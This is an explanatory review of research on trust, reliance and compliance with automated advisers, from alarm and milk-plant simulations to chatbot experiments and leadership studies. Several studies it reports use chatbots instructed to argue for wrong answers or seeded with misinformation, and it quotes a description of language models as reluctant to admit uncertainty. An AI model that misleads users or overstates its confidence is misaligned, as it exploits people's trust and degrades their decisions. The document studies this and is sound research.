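# Trust in automated advisers: how it forms, when it leads people to comply, and how it can be exploited

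## What trust, reliance and compliance mean, and how experiments measure them

Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists study trust in automated advisers to learn why people act on a machine's recommendations and whether they do so at the right times. In the 1980s, researchers worried about the operators of nuclear power plants and the users of early computer decision aids. Much of the newer work concerns chatbots that run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary prose. The vocabulary dates from the older work, and writers use it loosely, so two of them can use "reliance" to mean different things.

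One case helps to distinguish trust, reliance and compliance. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people puzzles, such as whether a bathtub full to the brim will overflow when the ice floating in it melts, and then had them discuss some of their answers with a chatbot. One participant discussed four questions with a chatbot that argued for the right answer each time. On the fifth question, the participant already had the right answer but switched to the wrong one after the chatbot argued for it.

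The participant gave up their own answer for the chatbot's, which an observer can record as reliance. Reliance is the observed use of an adviser's output in a decision, whatever the person feels about the adviser. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on an adviser despite the risk that the advice is bad, and it may or may not explain the switch. The observer would see the same switch whether the participant had come to trust the chatbot after four good answers or had simply found the argument convincing, been unsure all along, or wanted to finish the session.

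Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in an adviser that would justify trust, chiefly accuracy and good intent. The philosopher Onora O'Neill describes appropriate trust as "reasonable reliance on another's goodwill, competence, and reliability" (quoted in Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023, *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*). A good track record is evidence of trustworthiness, but it can mislead. The chatbot in the example had a perfect record over four questions, but it also had instructions, hidden from the participant, to persuade them of whichever answer the experimenters assigned, true or false.

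### Two meanings of compliance

In research on alarms, compliance has a narrow technical meaning. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished two responses to a warning system and named them compliance and reliance. *Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning* defines compliance as the tendency to act when the alert sounds, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting as long as it stays silent. For example, a nurse complies by getting up when a monitor beeps, and relies on the monitor by staying at the desk because it has not beeped.

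Whether to comply by getting up when the monitor beeps depends on how many of the beeps are false alarms, and whether to rely on it by staying seated when it is silent depends on how many emergencies it misses. In practice, people don't keep the two fully separate. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found in 2007 that false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, while misses lowered only reliance.

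Social psychologists use compliance more simply, to mean doing what one is asked. From here on, compliance means doing what an adviser recommends, and reliance keeps the broad meaning it had in the bathtub example. The alarm sense fits chatbots badly because they are rarely silent. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, call language models "notoriously reluctant to admit uncertainty". Compliance and reliance still differ a little in the broad sense, because someone who moves halfway towards an adviser's estimate has relied on it without fully complying.

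Willing compliance is compliance without force, threat or payment for complying. A train driver who obeys an automatic signal because the rules demand it is complying, but that tells a researcher little about trust. Participants can still be paid for accuracy. In some of their experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues gave participants ten cents for each correct answer and took ten cents for each wrong one, which gave them a reason to weigh the advice carefully but no reason to obey it. A person who complies willingly may still not trust the adviser, since people can freely follow advice they doubt.

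### The judge-adviser experiment

Much of the evidence comes from one design, the judge-adviser experiment, which runs like this:

1. The participant (the "judge") answers a question alone, and usually says how confident they are.
2. An adviser recommends an answer. The adviser may be a person, a machine or just a line of text on a screen.
3. The participant answers again. They are free to keep the first answer, adopt the adviser's or, if the answer is a number, settle somewhere in between.
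4. In some versions the experimenter then reveals the correct answer. This is feedback, and it shows the participant whether the advice was right.

Jones and colleagues followed this pattern with 30 two-option questions and a confidence slider. They picked five of the questions for each participant, who discussed each one with the adviser for up to five minutes before answering again. Repeating the cycle let the researchers give the adviser a good or bad track record and then test whether it mattered on the fifth question.

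Experimenters need each participant's first answer to distinguish those the adviser persuaded from those who already agreed. For the same reason, Jones and colleagues measured persuasion on the questions where adviser and participant disagreed.

Some experiments don't ask participants for an answer before they see advice. Marcoccia and colleagues compared people who could consult an AI system with people who could not. This shows how much advice changes a group's answers, but not which members changed theirs. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), the experimenters planted misinformation in a chatbot's responses and measured how much of it appeared in each participant's finished work. This method suits writing tasks, where there is no single answer to change.

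### Measuring a change of mind

For numerical questions the standard measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first answer to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a participant first estimates 100, the adviser says 200, and the participant settles on 150. The weight given to the advice is (150 − 100) / (200 − 100), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. If the participant and adviser are equally accurate and make independent errors, a weight of 0.5 is about right, because averaging cancels some of the error. People commonly give advice less weight than that, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. One explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own answer but not those behind the adviser's.

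The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first answer. When the two are close, small changes in the final answer produce large changes in the weight. For example, a participant who starts at 100, hears 102 and ends at 104 gets a weight of 2.

When a question has only two options, participants cannot move part of the way toward the advice, so experiments measure the switch rate, which is the share of disagreements with the adviser in which the participant ends up on the adviser's side. Some switches would happen by chance, and how many depends on the participant's confidence in the first answer. Someone who was guessing may well guess differently the second time, whereas someone who was certain will hardly ever change without a reason. Jones and colleagues therefore used a chance baseline of (1 − c)/2, rather than the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss, where c is the participant's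 confidence in the first answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Under this baseline, a pure guesser (c = 0) would switch half the time by chance, a participant with 95 per cent confidence would switch 2.5 per cent of the time, and a certain participant would never switch.

This changes how the results read. In their first experiment, participants discussed the kind of question they had felt least sure about with a chatbot that had already been wrong four times running, and 61 per cent switched to its answer. The chance baseline in that experiment averaged 40 per cent. In their third experiment a chatbot with the same dismal record disputed a correct answer that participants felt very sure of. There 21 per cent switched, against a baseline of about 2.8 per cent. The raw rates are 40 points apart, but the excess over chance is 21 points in one case and 18 in the other. (Only the first excess was statistically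 significant.)

The baseline comes from a model of guessing based on the assumption that stated confidence translates directly into a chance of changing one's mind. None of the four experiments tested this assumption by including a group that answered twice with no advice in between. Switch rates also don't capture smaller changes. A participant who drops from 95 per cent sure to 60 per cent sure but keeps the same answer counts as unmoved, so Jones and colleagues also recorded changes in confidence.

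### When following advice is a mistake

Neither the weight of advice nor the switch rate depends on who was right. In the worked example, the weight is 0.5 whether the true figure is 200 or 100, even though the participant's estimate improved in the first case and went from correct to wrong in the second. Judging the decision also requires knowing whether the advice was right. Combining that with whether the participant followed the advice gives four possible outcomes.

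| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) also defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI predictions and under-reliance as rejecting correct ones. Earlier writers on automation drew much the same contrast between misuse and disuse.

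Whether a high rate of compliance is good or bad depends on how accurate the adviser is. Suppose people follow an adviser 80 per cent of the time on questions they cannot answer themselves. They should probably follow it more if it is right 95 per cent of the time, but they are following it far too often if it is right only 20 per cent of the time.

Over-reliance is not always an error of judgement. Suppose a person would get 60 out of 100 questions right alone, and has an adviser that gets 90 right. If they always follow the adviser, they over-rely on it in the ten cases where it is wrong, but they still get the best score available unless they have some way of spotting those ten errors.

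Marcoccia and colleagues similarly argue that following AI advice is usually rational, so a high rate of use proves little. They therefore chose questions that their language model almost always got wrong, about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could decline to answer. In one experiment, participants without AI declined 44 per cent of the questions, compared with 3 per cent for those who could consult it. An experiment that forced participants to choose between two answers could not have detected that people had stopped saying "I don't know".

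The experiments show that people followed bad advice, but it is less clear whether they were foolish to do so. Participants had little reason to expect the system to fail on these questions in particular, and the researchers found that several stronger models answered most of them correctly fairly often. Because the advice was nearly always wrong, the experiments also cannot detect under-reliance.

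Some experiments ask questions that have no correct answer. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 participants whether an invented city should set aside a risk budget for a flood barrier. Participants read the experts' recommendation, made a decision, talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and decided again. Whatever the assistant's style, most of those who had first approved the budget then rejected it. The assistant had a great deal of influence, but researchers can't score these reversals as over-reliance, because the decision is a matter of opinion.

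Calibration is the match between how far people trust or rely on an adviser and how accurate it is. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, two 1994 papers defined it differently: Lee and Moray wrote of a match between a person's trust and the automation's capability, while Bauhs and Cooke meant the relation between the user's reliance and the system's reliability. The difference matters in practice, because Bauhs and Cooke found that information about an expert system helped people judge how reliable it was but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

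### Asking people and watching them

Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire and reliance by what people do, and the two can differ sharply. In the first experiment of Jones and colleagues, a chatbot was wrong four times in a row, yet 61 per cent of participants still followed its advice on the fifth question. Asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, participants gave it 2.5 on a seven-point scale. Jones and colleagues read this as a gap between attitude and behaviour. They are probably right, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. Participants filled in the survey after learning the answer to the fifth question, so some had just found out that the chatbot had misled them again. They were also predicting their own behaviour, which is not quite the same as reporting how they felt.

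Other questionnaires measure a general readiness to trust, before people have any contact with the machine. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, examined a popular 12-item inventory designed for online shopping. Its creators had checked it only against what people said they would do. In three datasets on people working with robots, it predicted compliance less well than simple records of each person's early choices.

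Behavioural measures avoid that problem but don't show why people relied on the advice. In the experiment with planted misinformation, some users hesitated over the chatbot's response and asked follow-up questions before adopting it. Scoring only the finished answers would not distinguish them from users who pasted the text without reading it. Researchers also can't infer a change in trust from a change in behaviour. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that features of the task can alter how much people rely on advice without changing the trust they report. In the flood-barrier experiment, Yazan and colleagues found that participants who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly relied on the assistant more but did not trust it more.

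Researchers can agree on these definitions and still disagree about what produces willing compliance. One view is that people learn to trust a machine by observing how well it performs. Another is that they trust it in much the way Michelle Bligh describes people trusting leaders. A third is that people often follow a machine without trusting it, for instance through automation bias, which means using an automated recommendation instead of checking other available information.

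## The view that people learn trust from a machine's performance

Some human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, define trust as a person's estimate of a machine's reliability. People revise this estimate as they watch the machine succeed and fail, and use it to decide whether to rely on the machine or do the job themselves. Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) cites Riley's 1994 definition of trust as an operator's own estimate of how likely the automation is to get its next action right. Other researchers treat trust as an attitude based on such an estimate. On both views, people who see a machine do well should come to depend on it more.

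The view is appealing partly because it explains opposite mistakes in the same way. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let it drift off course for 24 hours after the automatic navigation system malfunctioned, and paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their benefit. The crew overestimated their system while the operators underestimated theirs, and better information about their machines might have corrected both mistakes.

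### Muir's theory and the simulated milk plant

According to Mehrotra and colleagues, Muir presented a model of trust in computer decision aids in 1987. She based it on two accounts of trust between people. The first, by the sociologist Bernard Barber, treats trust as a set of expectations, chiefly that others will be competent and will meet their responsibilities. The second, from a study of close relationships by Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, holds that partners first learn to predict each other's actions, then come to see each other as dependable, and finally have faith in how the other will behave in situations they have never faced together. Muir expected trust in an unfamiliar machine to grow in the same order.

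Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, tested the theory with a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Jieun Lee later reprogrammed the task. In her version, raw milk flows from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk that reaches between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurised, while hotter milk burns and cooler milk returns to the vat. The operator sets the steam by hand but can leave the pump rate to an automatic controller. The aim is to pasteurise as much milk as possible without letting the vat run dry.

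The experimenters then introduced faults. In Jieun Lee's version, the pump delivered exactly the requested rate, 10 per cent too much every time, or an amount that varied randomly around the request. The display could also be accurate, 10 per cent too high or randomly wrong, so an accurate pump might have a misleading display. Each operator worked through all nine combinations and rated their trust after every run.

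Muir and Moray's results mostly support the learning view. Operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. They used the automation when they trusted it, took over by hand when they distrusted it, and monitored it less the more they trusted it. Distrust of one function spread to other functions of the same component but not to independent components.

Any sign of incompetence lowered operators' trust, even a fault that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Even operators who were only estimating how much milk the plant would produce could reasonably worry after a harmless fault, because it was evidence that the machine might later make a damaging one.

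However, the order was the reverse of what was expected, with faith best predicting overall trust at the start, followed by dependability and then predictability. Lee and See suggest that this happened because operators read a description of the automation's purpose before they had seen much of it in action. People can therefore base their initial trust on what others tell them and revise it later.

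A later replication did not find the reversed sequence either. Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with twelve male students, three of whom she excluded because they let the plant crash. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) reports that dependability was the best predictor of trust at every stage. The learning view does not require a fixed sequence, but the replication also found a weaker link between trust and use. The correlation between overall trust and time spent in automatic mode was 0.31, so trust accounted for about a tenth of the variation. Three of the operators ran the pump only by hand and three only automatically, regardless of the faults. The faults were mild, and average scores stayed at 88 per cent or above in every condition, so operators may have had little reason to switch.

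### How trust falls and recovers

Lee and Moray used a similar plant to follow trust over time. They found that a fault did not have its whole effect at once. Trust fell over several trials, and when the fault went away it recovered over several more. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation describes this pattern. In its simplest form, such an equation is:

dT/dt = (P − T)/τ

Here T is the person's trust, P is the level of trust that the machine's present performance would justify, and τ, the time constant, sets how quickly T moves toward P. As an invented example, suppose trust stands at 80 out of 100, a fault cuts the justified level to 50, and τ is two trials. Trust falls to about 61 after two trials and about 54 after four. The decline is fastest at first and then levels off.

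The simple equation also implies that trust will return to its old level if the machine's performance does. In the 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray, trust did not recover fully. Lee and See plausibly suggest that operators who had switched to manual control could no longer watch the automatic pump working, and so missed evidence that might have changed their minds.

When a fault was permanent, trust fell until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it, and then began to rise again. People will even rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault in advance. In other experiments, a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant error. Operators therefore estimate something closer to whether they can get the result they want with the machine than to its percentage of correct outputs.

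Lee and See report that a machine's worst behaviour has an outsized effect on people's trust in it, and that a bad start leaves trust and reliance lower even after reliability improves. Some studies suggest that trust drops sharply once reliability falls below a certain point, but estimates of that point range from 60 to 90 per cent. Lee and See conclude that no single figure applies to every system.

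### Trust and self-confidence

A person who doubts a machine may still use it if they doubt their own ability more. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee (1992) ran four experiments in which operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant rated their trust in its three automatic controllers and their confidence in manual control. Operators tended to use manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust was low, and the automatic controllers when the reverse was true.

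In the second experiment, a statistical model combining trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the three controllers. That is far more than the tenth in Jieun Lee's replication, but the figures are not directly comparable. John Lee's model was autoregressive, so it predicted what operators would do partly from what they had just done. Some of the variance it explained therefore reflects people carrying on as before, and some reflects lasting differences between them. Parasuraman and Riley, reviewing the field in 1997, thought that individual differences and interactions between trust, workload and risk made automation use difficult to predict.

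A study of a car navigation aid also supports the role of self-confidence. Errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. Drivers in the familiar city could use their own knowledge of the streets instead, and they probably also spotted the errors more easily.

Self-confidence can also be inaccurate. Liu, Fuld and Wickens gave participants automation that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did, yet the participants had more confidence in themselves. Someone can therefore judge a machine's accuracy correctly and still rely on it too little because they overrate their own accuracy.

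### False alarms and misses

People can learn two things from an alarm's record: how often its alerts are right and how often its silences are. Suppose a hospital monitor makes 1,000 checks, 50 of them during real emergencies. It sounds in 45 of the emergencies, misses five and gives 90 false alarms. A nurse who hears it will find a real emergency one time in three (45 out of 135), but when it is silent, there is no emergency 860 times out of 865. If nurses judged alerts and silences separately, they would become slower to respond to alerts but keep trusting the silences.

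Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found that false alarms lower reliance as well as compliance, which suggests that people don't keep the two separate. In the example, a nurse who hears many false alarms would also stop depending on silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, although that sign is nearly always correct.

One explanation is that people judge the alarm as a single device, much as Muir and Moray's operators let distrust spread between functions of one component. Another is that a false alarm is hard to overlook, while people may not find out about a miss until much later, if at all. The result matters to designers because making an alarm more sensitive usually reduces misses but increases false alarms, which could lead staff to ignore the alarm when it sounds and distrust it when it is silent.

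People also learn from what they hear about a machine. Lee and See cite work by Bliss and colleagues in which people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms. A rumour that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted the delay.

### Lee and See on performance, process and purpose

Lee and See brought these findings together in a review that, according to Jieun Lee, supplied the definition of trust that almost all later studies of automation have used. They define it as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Following an earlier distinction by Lee and Moray, they name three kinds of information on which people can base that attitude:

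- Performance is what the machine does, including its past reliability and its ability to do the task at hand.
- Process is how the machine works, and whether its methods suit the situation.
- Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as the designers intended.

A driver might trust a navigation system because it has found good routes all year, because they know it uses live traffic reports, or because they believe its makers designed it to save drivers time. People also infer one of these reasons from another. A year of good routes suggests that the method is sound, and knowing the method helps a driver guess when it will fail. Lee and See argue that trust based on several of these reasons is more stable than trust based on only one. They accept that machines have no intentions, so they treat a machine's purpose as what its designers intended it to do.

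Lee and See think that people reason about evidence, place a machine in a familiar category and respond to it emotionally, and that the emotional response has the most influence on trust. They think calculation is useful for judging how much people should trust a machine but may not describe how people come to trust it. The strict version of the learning view, in which trust is just an estimate of reliability, goes further than its best-known advocates do.

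Lee and See say designers should aim for calibration, where trust matches what the machine can do. They also consider resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If one controller works 60 per cent of the time and another 95 per cent, a person who trusts them almost equally has poor resolution. Specificity is how much trust depends on the particular function or moment rather than the system as a whole. A driver with high specificity might trust the navigation system on motorways but not in a new housing estate.

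Calibrating trust can require lowering it as well as raising it. EATMP's *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (2003), a literature review on European air traffic management, aimed at "facilitating and fostering human trust" in such systems. Fostering trust is the same as calibrating it only where controllers trust the systems less than the systems deserve.

### An updating rule

A simple model shows how learning from performance could work. It is an illustration, and none of the experiments above tested it. The user's belief about an adviser's accuracy takes the form of a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a proportion. A user who starts at Beta(a, b) believes roughly what they would believe after seeing the adviser succeed a times and fail b times. If they then observe s successes and f failures:

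expected accuracy = (a + s) / (a + b + s + f)

The user follows the advice when this figure is higher than their own accuracy.

Two hypothetical users, Ana and Ben, would each get half the questions right alone. Ana's initial belief about the adviser's accuracy is Beta(8, 2), with a mean of 0.80. Ben's is Beta(3, 2), with a mean of 0.60. At first both follow the advice. The adviser then makes a series of errors, and both users see every one.

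| Errors observed | Ana's estimate | Ben's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 1 | 8/11 = 0.73 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| 2 | 8/12 = 0.67 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| 4 | 8/14 = 0.57 | 3/9 = 0.33 |
| 6 | 8/16 = 0.50 | 3/11 = 0.27 |

Ben stops following the adviser after the first error, because his estimate of its accuracy no longer exceeds his own accuracy. After four errors, Ana still expects the adviser to do better than she would, and she stops following it only after the sixth. She has learned from every error, but she began with a higher opinion of the adviser and more confidence in that opinion. Confidence has a separate effect, since a user who started at Beta(80, 20) would also begin at 0.80, but four errors would lower their estimate only to 0.77.

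Someone can therefore learn from an adviser's performance and still follow it after it has been wrong four times in a row. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the 61 per cent who sided with such a chatbot may have started with beliefs like Ana's. But a researcher who is free to choose the starting beliefs after seeing the results can make the rule fit almost anything. A fair test has to measure people's expectations, and their confidence in them, before they receive any advice.

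The rule is also too simple, as the plant experiments show. It counts every error equally, whereas operators reacted more strongly to unpredictable faults. It also leaves out the order of events, although a bad start can have lasting effects. The rule can explain some of those effects if people stop watching a machine once they stop using it. After four errors, Ben would need to see four correct answers in a row before he followed the adviser again (7/13, or about 0.54), and he won't see them if he has stopped looking at its answers.

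Without feedback, Ana's estimate stays at 0.80 and Ben's at 0.60, and both keep following the advice even if the adviser is always wrong.

### Errors that people cannot see

If people learn trust from an adviser's performance, experiments should find that they follow it more after seeing it succeed and less after seeing it fail. Its accuracy should make no difference if they never find out whether it was right. They should follow it less on questions where they have good reason to trust their own answer. An adviser's manner should matter only so far as people take it as a sign of accuracy, so a friendly adviser and a curt one with the same visible record should end up with equal influence.

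The main difficulty with this view is that people often cannot see the errors they are supposed to learn from. Trusting a machine can itself make people miss its errors. In John Lee's fourth experiment, operators more often monitored the automation they distrusted, and Muir and Moray found the same relationship. An operator who trusts a controller checks it less, catches fewer of its faults, and so has less reason to lower their trust. Lee and See accept that trust may keep growing in this way despite occasional faults.

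Distrust can also keep people from seeing how well a system performs, as it did for the operators who switched to manual control. Gurney and colleagues describe how a small initial difference in trust can then widen. Given the same reliable system, a person inclined to trust it follows its advice, gets a good result and follows it again, while a more wary person never follows the advice at all.

How much of a machine's record people see also depends on what the machine does. Lee and See contrast automation that points out possible targets, whose performance people can check without relying on it, with automation that runs a pump, whose performance they can observe only after switching it on. Advice falls between the two. A user can read a chatbot's answer without acting on it, but can't tell just from reading it whether it is right, and may have asked because they didn't know enough to judge.

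Researchers who hold the learning view reply that this is a fault in the information people receive, and that designers can supply what is missing. Lee and See recommend displays and training that show what the automation has done, how it works and what it is for. They warn that making this information available is not enough, because it also has to suit the way people form trust. They add that if failures are rare and checking takes time away from other work, the best policy may be to check only occasionally and accept that some errors will get through.

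Evidence is mixed on whether telling people how reliable a machine is changes how much they rely on it. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a study in which Wang and colleagues tested an aid that helped soldiers tell friend from foe. People who knew how reliable the aid was relied on its feedback more than people who did not. Bauhs and Cooke's participants, by contrast, became better judges of an expert system but hardly more willing to take its advice. If that result is typical, designers could correct people's estimates of a machine's reliability without changing how much they rely on it.

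The reply also depends on designers knowing how reliable the machine is for the task. A manufacturer can measure how often a pump controller fails and display the figure, but a chatbot answers questions on almost anything. It may be excellent on one subject and nearly always wrong on another, as it was on the film details that Marcoccia and colleagues chose. An average accuracy figure would not have helped their participants much, because they needed to know how likely the chatbot was to be right about the colour of a football team's uniform.

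## The view that trust in a machine works like trust in a leader

Michelle Bligh's *Leadership and Trust* (2017), which concerns leaders and their followers at work, defines trust as an expectation that one can rely on another person's words and actions, and that the person means well. An operator estimating a pump controller's reliability has no reason to ask whether it means well. Researchers who compare machines with leaders think that chatbot users do ask a similar question, and that their answer affects whether they take the chatbot's advice.

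According to Bligh, trust matters most when one party is at risk from another. Leaders and followers differ by definition in status and power, so followers are usually at risk. A manager can deny someone a promotion, assign them the worst shifts or take credit for their work. *Do I Trust You to Lead the Way*, an earlier chapter by Bligh and Kohles, calls trust the main "currency" in which leaders and followers exchange power and influence, and adds that followers can deceive their leaders too.

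Bligh also thinks trust can protect employees against some of the effects of bad experiences at work. For instance, an employee who trusts their manager might blame a disappointing pay rise on the budget rather than on spite. If people trust chatbots in the same way, they will excuse errors that they would count against the machine if they were only estimating its reliability.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

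Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, asked why a person trusts one colleague more than another. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something important to the person, whether or not the person can monitor or control them. Earlier writers had listed as many as ten qualities that earn trust. Mayer and colleagues reduced them to three:

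- Ability is skill in a particular area. People may trust a brilliant analyst with a forecast but not with a call to an important customer.
- Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity is keeping to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable.

A person can have any of these qualities without the others. Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee deciding whether to confide in a mentor. A capable and honest mentor with no attachment to the employee might use an admitted mistake however best helps the company. A kind mentor who doesn't know what to share with whom could accidentally wreck the employee's career.

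Mayer and colleagues don't think predictability is enough for trust. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees know what to expect, so they keep bad news to themselves. A defender of the learning view could answer that these employees have learned that the boss is reliably harmful. But then trust requires an estimate of how someone will treat the person who depends on them, not just how often they are right, so motives matter again.

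In the model, people also revise their opinion of someone's ability, benevolence or integrity after taking a risk on them, depending on how they explain the outcome. Suppose a financial adviser recommends a fund that loses money. A client who blames poor analysis of the stock market may still ask the adviser about mortgages, while one who discovers that the adviser earned a commission on the fund may stop asking for any advice. A simple tally of outcomes would not capture this difference, because it would record one failure in both cases.

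Some field evidence supports the three grounds. In *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, Mayer and Davis (1999) followed employees for 14 months, during which their company introduced an appraisal system that the employees found more acceptable. Trust in top management rose, and employees' opinions of management's ability, benevolence and integrity helped explain the link between their view of the appraisals and their trust. This is fairly good evidence about what raises trust, but it does not show whether employees then did more of what management asked.

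### Trust and behaviour at work

Dirks and Ferrin (2002), in *Trust in Leadership*, combined results from 106 independent samples, with 27,103 people in total, to see how trust in leaders relates to attitudes and behaviour. Some of their correlations were:

| Measure | Correlation with trust in a leader |
|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 0.51 |
| Commitment to the organisation | 0.49 |
| Intention to quit | −0.40 |
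| Belief in information from the leader | 0.35 |
| Commitment to decisions | 0.24 |
| Job performance | 0.16 |

Trust in leaders shares about a quarter of its variation with job satisfaction but less than 3 per cent with job performance. These shares are the squares of the correlations. Part of the difference comes from how researchers measured satisfaction and performance. Employees reported both their trust and their satisfaction, so a generally cheerful person could score high on both, whereas the performance figures came from supervisors' ratings or records such as sales. Dirks and Ferrin doubt that this accounts for the whole gap.

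The results also depended on which leader employees had in mind. Trust in a direct leader correlated at 0.17 with performance, while trust in senior leadership correlated at 0.00, though the second figure comes from only three samples. Commitment to the organisation correlated more strongly with trust in senior leadership (0.57) than with trust in a direct leader (0.44). People may similarly trust a chatbot and the company behind it to different degrees, and a survey that asks about "AI" in general would not show the difference.

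None of these correlations shows that trust makes people comply. Most of the studies measured everything at one time, so they can't establish whether trust came first. An employee who performs well may get better treatment and come to trust the manager as a result, or a well-run company may produce both trust and good work. Dirks and Ferrin warn about this. Also, none of the measures is of compliance itself. The closest is commitment to decisions, which is an attitude, and it shares only about 6 per cent of its variation with trust.

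Employees also want to keep their jobs, so their obedience is weak evidence of willing compliance. Trust in an authority doesn't reliably lead to obedience, either. Gurney and colleagues cite findings from the pandemic that more trusting Europeans complied more with government policies, whereas compliance in Singapore was poor despite general trust in the government.

Dirks and Ferrin found much larger correlations between trust and the way leaders treat people. Trust correlated at 0.65 with respectful personal treatment and 0.61 with fair procedures, but at −0.01 with the length of the relationship. The near-zero correlation with length is consistent with people learning from experience, because employees who get to know a bad manager should come to trust them less. The correlations with respectful treatment and fair procedures suggest that followers pay close attention to how a leader reaches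 decisions as well as to how the decisions turn out.

### Accepting decisions from authorities

Tom Tyler, a psychologist who studies why people obey the law, explains willing compliance mainly by fair treatment. In a podcast interview for the University of Virginia School of Law, he argues that whether people think the law is legitimate matters as much as whether they expect to be caught. He distinguishes compliance from acceptance. People follow rules when a police officer is standing in front of them, but only those who accept the rules will keep following them after the officer leaves.

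In *Trust in the Law*, Tyler and Huo surveyed people in Oakland and Los Angeles who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. People were more willing to accept a decision, even one they disagreed with, when they thought the authorities had treated them fairly and trusted the authorities' motives. Huo and Tyler's *How Different Ethnic Groups React to Legal Authority* reports on more than 1,600 telephone interviews in the same cities about encounters ranging from parking tickets to emergency calls. African Americans and Latinos reported unfair treatment more often than whites did, but all three groups cared more about a fair process than about the result.

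One plausible reason is that people can judge fairness and motives more easily than they can judge whether a decision is right. A driver in traffic court may not know enough law to tell whether the judge applied it correctly, but can tell whether the judge listened. Similarly, a person asking a chatbot about a rash can't check the diagnosis, but can see whether the chatbot asked sensible questions and seemed to take the problem seriously. The learning view has trouble explaining how people come to trust an adviser whose errors they can't see. Tyler's work suggests that they may rely on signs of fairness and good motives instead.

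Like many surveys, these relied on people describing their feelings after the event, so someone who had already decided to accept a fine may have remembered the officer more kindly. According to *The Dark Side of Institutional Trust*, MacCoun warned in 2005 that research on fair procedures implies that people can be manipulated, because an authority could learn to appear fair without being fair.

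### The same article from two sources

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by keeping the advice the same and changing only who seems to give it. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave college students articles on four current questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Some students read that the submarine article came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The students stated their opinions some days before reading, straight after, and four weeks later.

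Across the four topics, the share of readers who moved towards the article's position exceeded the share who moved away by 23 percentage points when they thought a credible source had written it, and by about 7 points when they did not. Both groups remembered the facts equally well, so the readers who distrusted the source had taken in the arguments and discounted them. After four weeks the difference had disappeared. Some readers persuaded by credible sources had moved back towards their earlier views, while some who had resisted the less credible sources had moved towards the article's position, perhaps because they remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source.

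The text was identical, so the immediate difference must come from what readers believed about the source. But Oppenheimer was better qualified than *Pravda* and also seemed more honest to American students in 1951, so the experiment can't separate the effect of ability from that of good intent. A supporter of the learning view could say that students relied on Oppenheimer's reputation for being right. The pattern also failed on one topic, the future of cinemas, where a gossip columnist whom students rated untrustworthy persuaded slightly more of them than *Fortune* magazine did.

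### From people to computers

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in *The Media Equation* (1996) that people follow the same social rules with computers as with each other, even though they know computers are not people. They took established findings about how two people interact and repeated the experiments with a computer in place of one of the people.

One of the experiments concerned advice directly. In *Can Computers Be Teammates?* (1996), Nass, Fogg and Moon asked 56 participants to imagine being stranded in a desert and to rank a set of items by usefulness for survival. Each participant discussed the ranking with a computer, which gave a different one, and then made a final ranking. The experimenters told some participants that they and the computer would be evaluated together, and told others that only their own work counted. Separately, they gave some participants a team identity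 shared with the computer.

Participants who expected a joint evaluation thought the computer's information was better and friendlier, and they moved their final rankings closer to the computer's. The shared identity had no such effect. Since the joint evaluation did not make the computer more likely to be right about deserts, the result fits the view that people follow advice partly because of their relationship with the adviser. However, participants who knew that their score depended on the computer may also have paid more attention to its advice.

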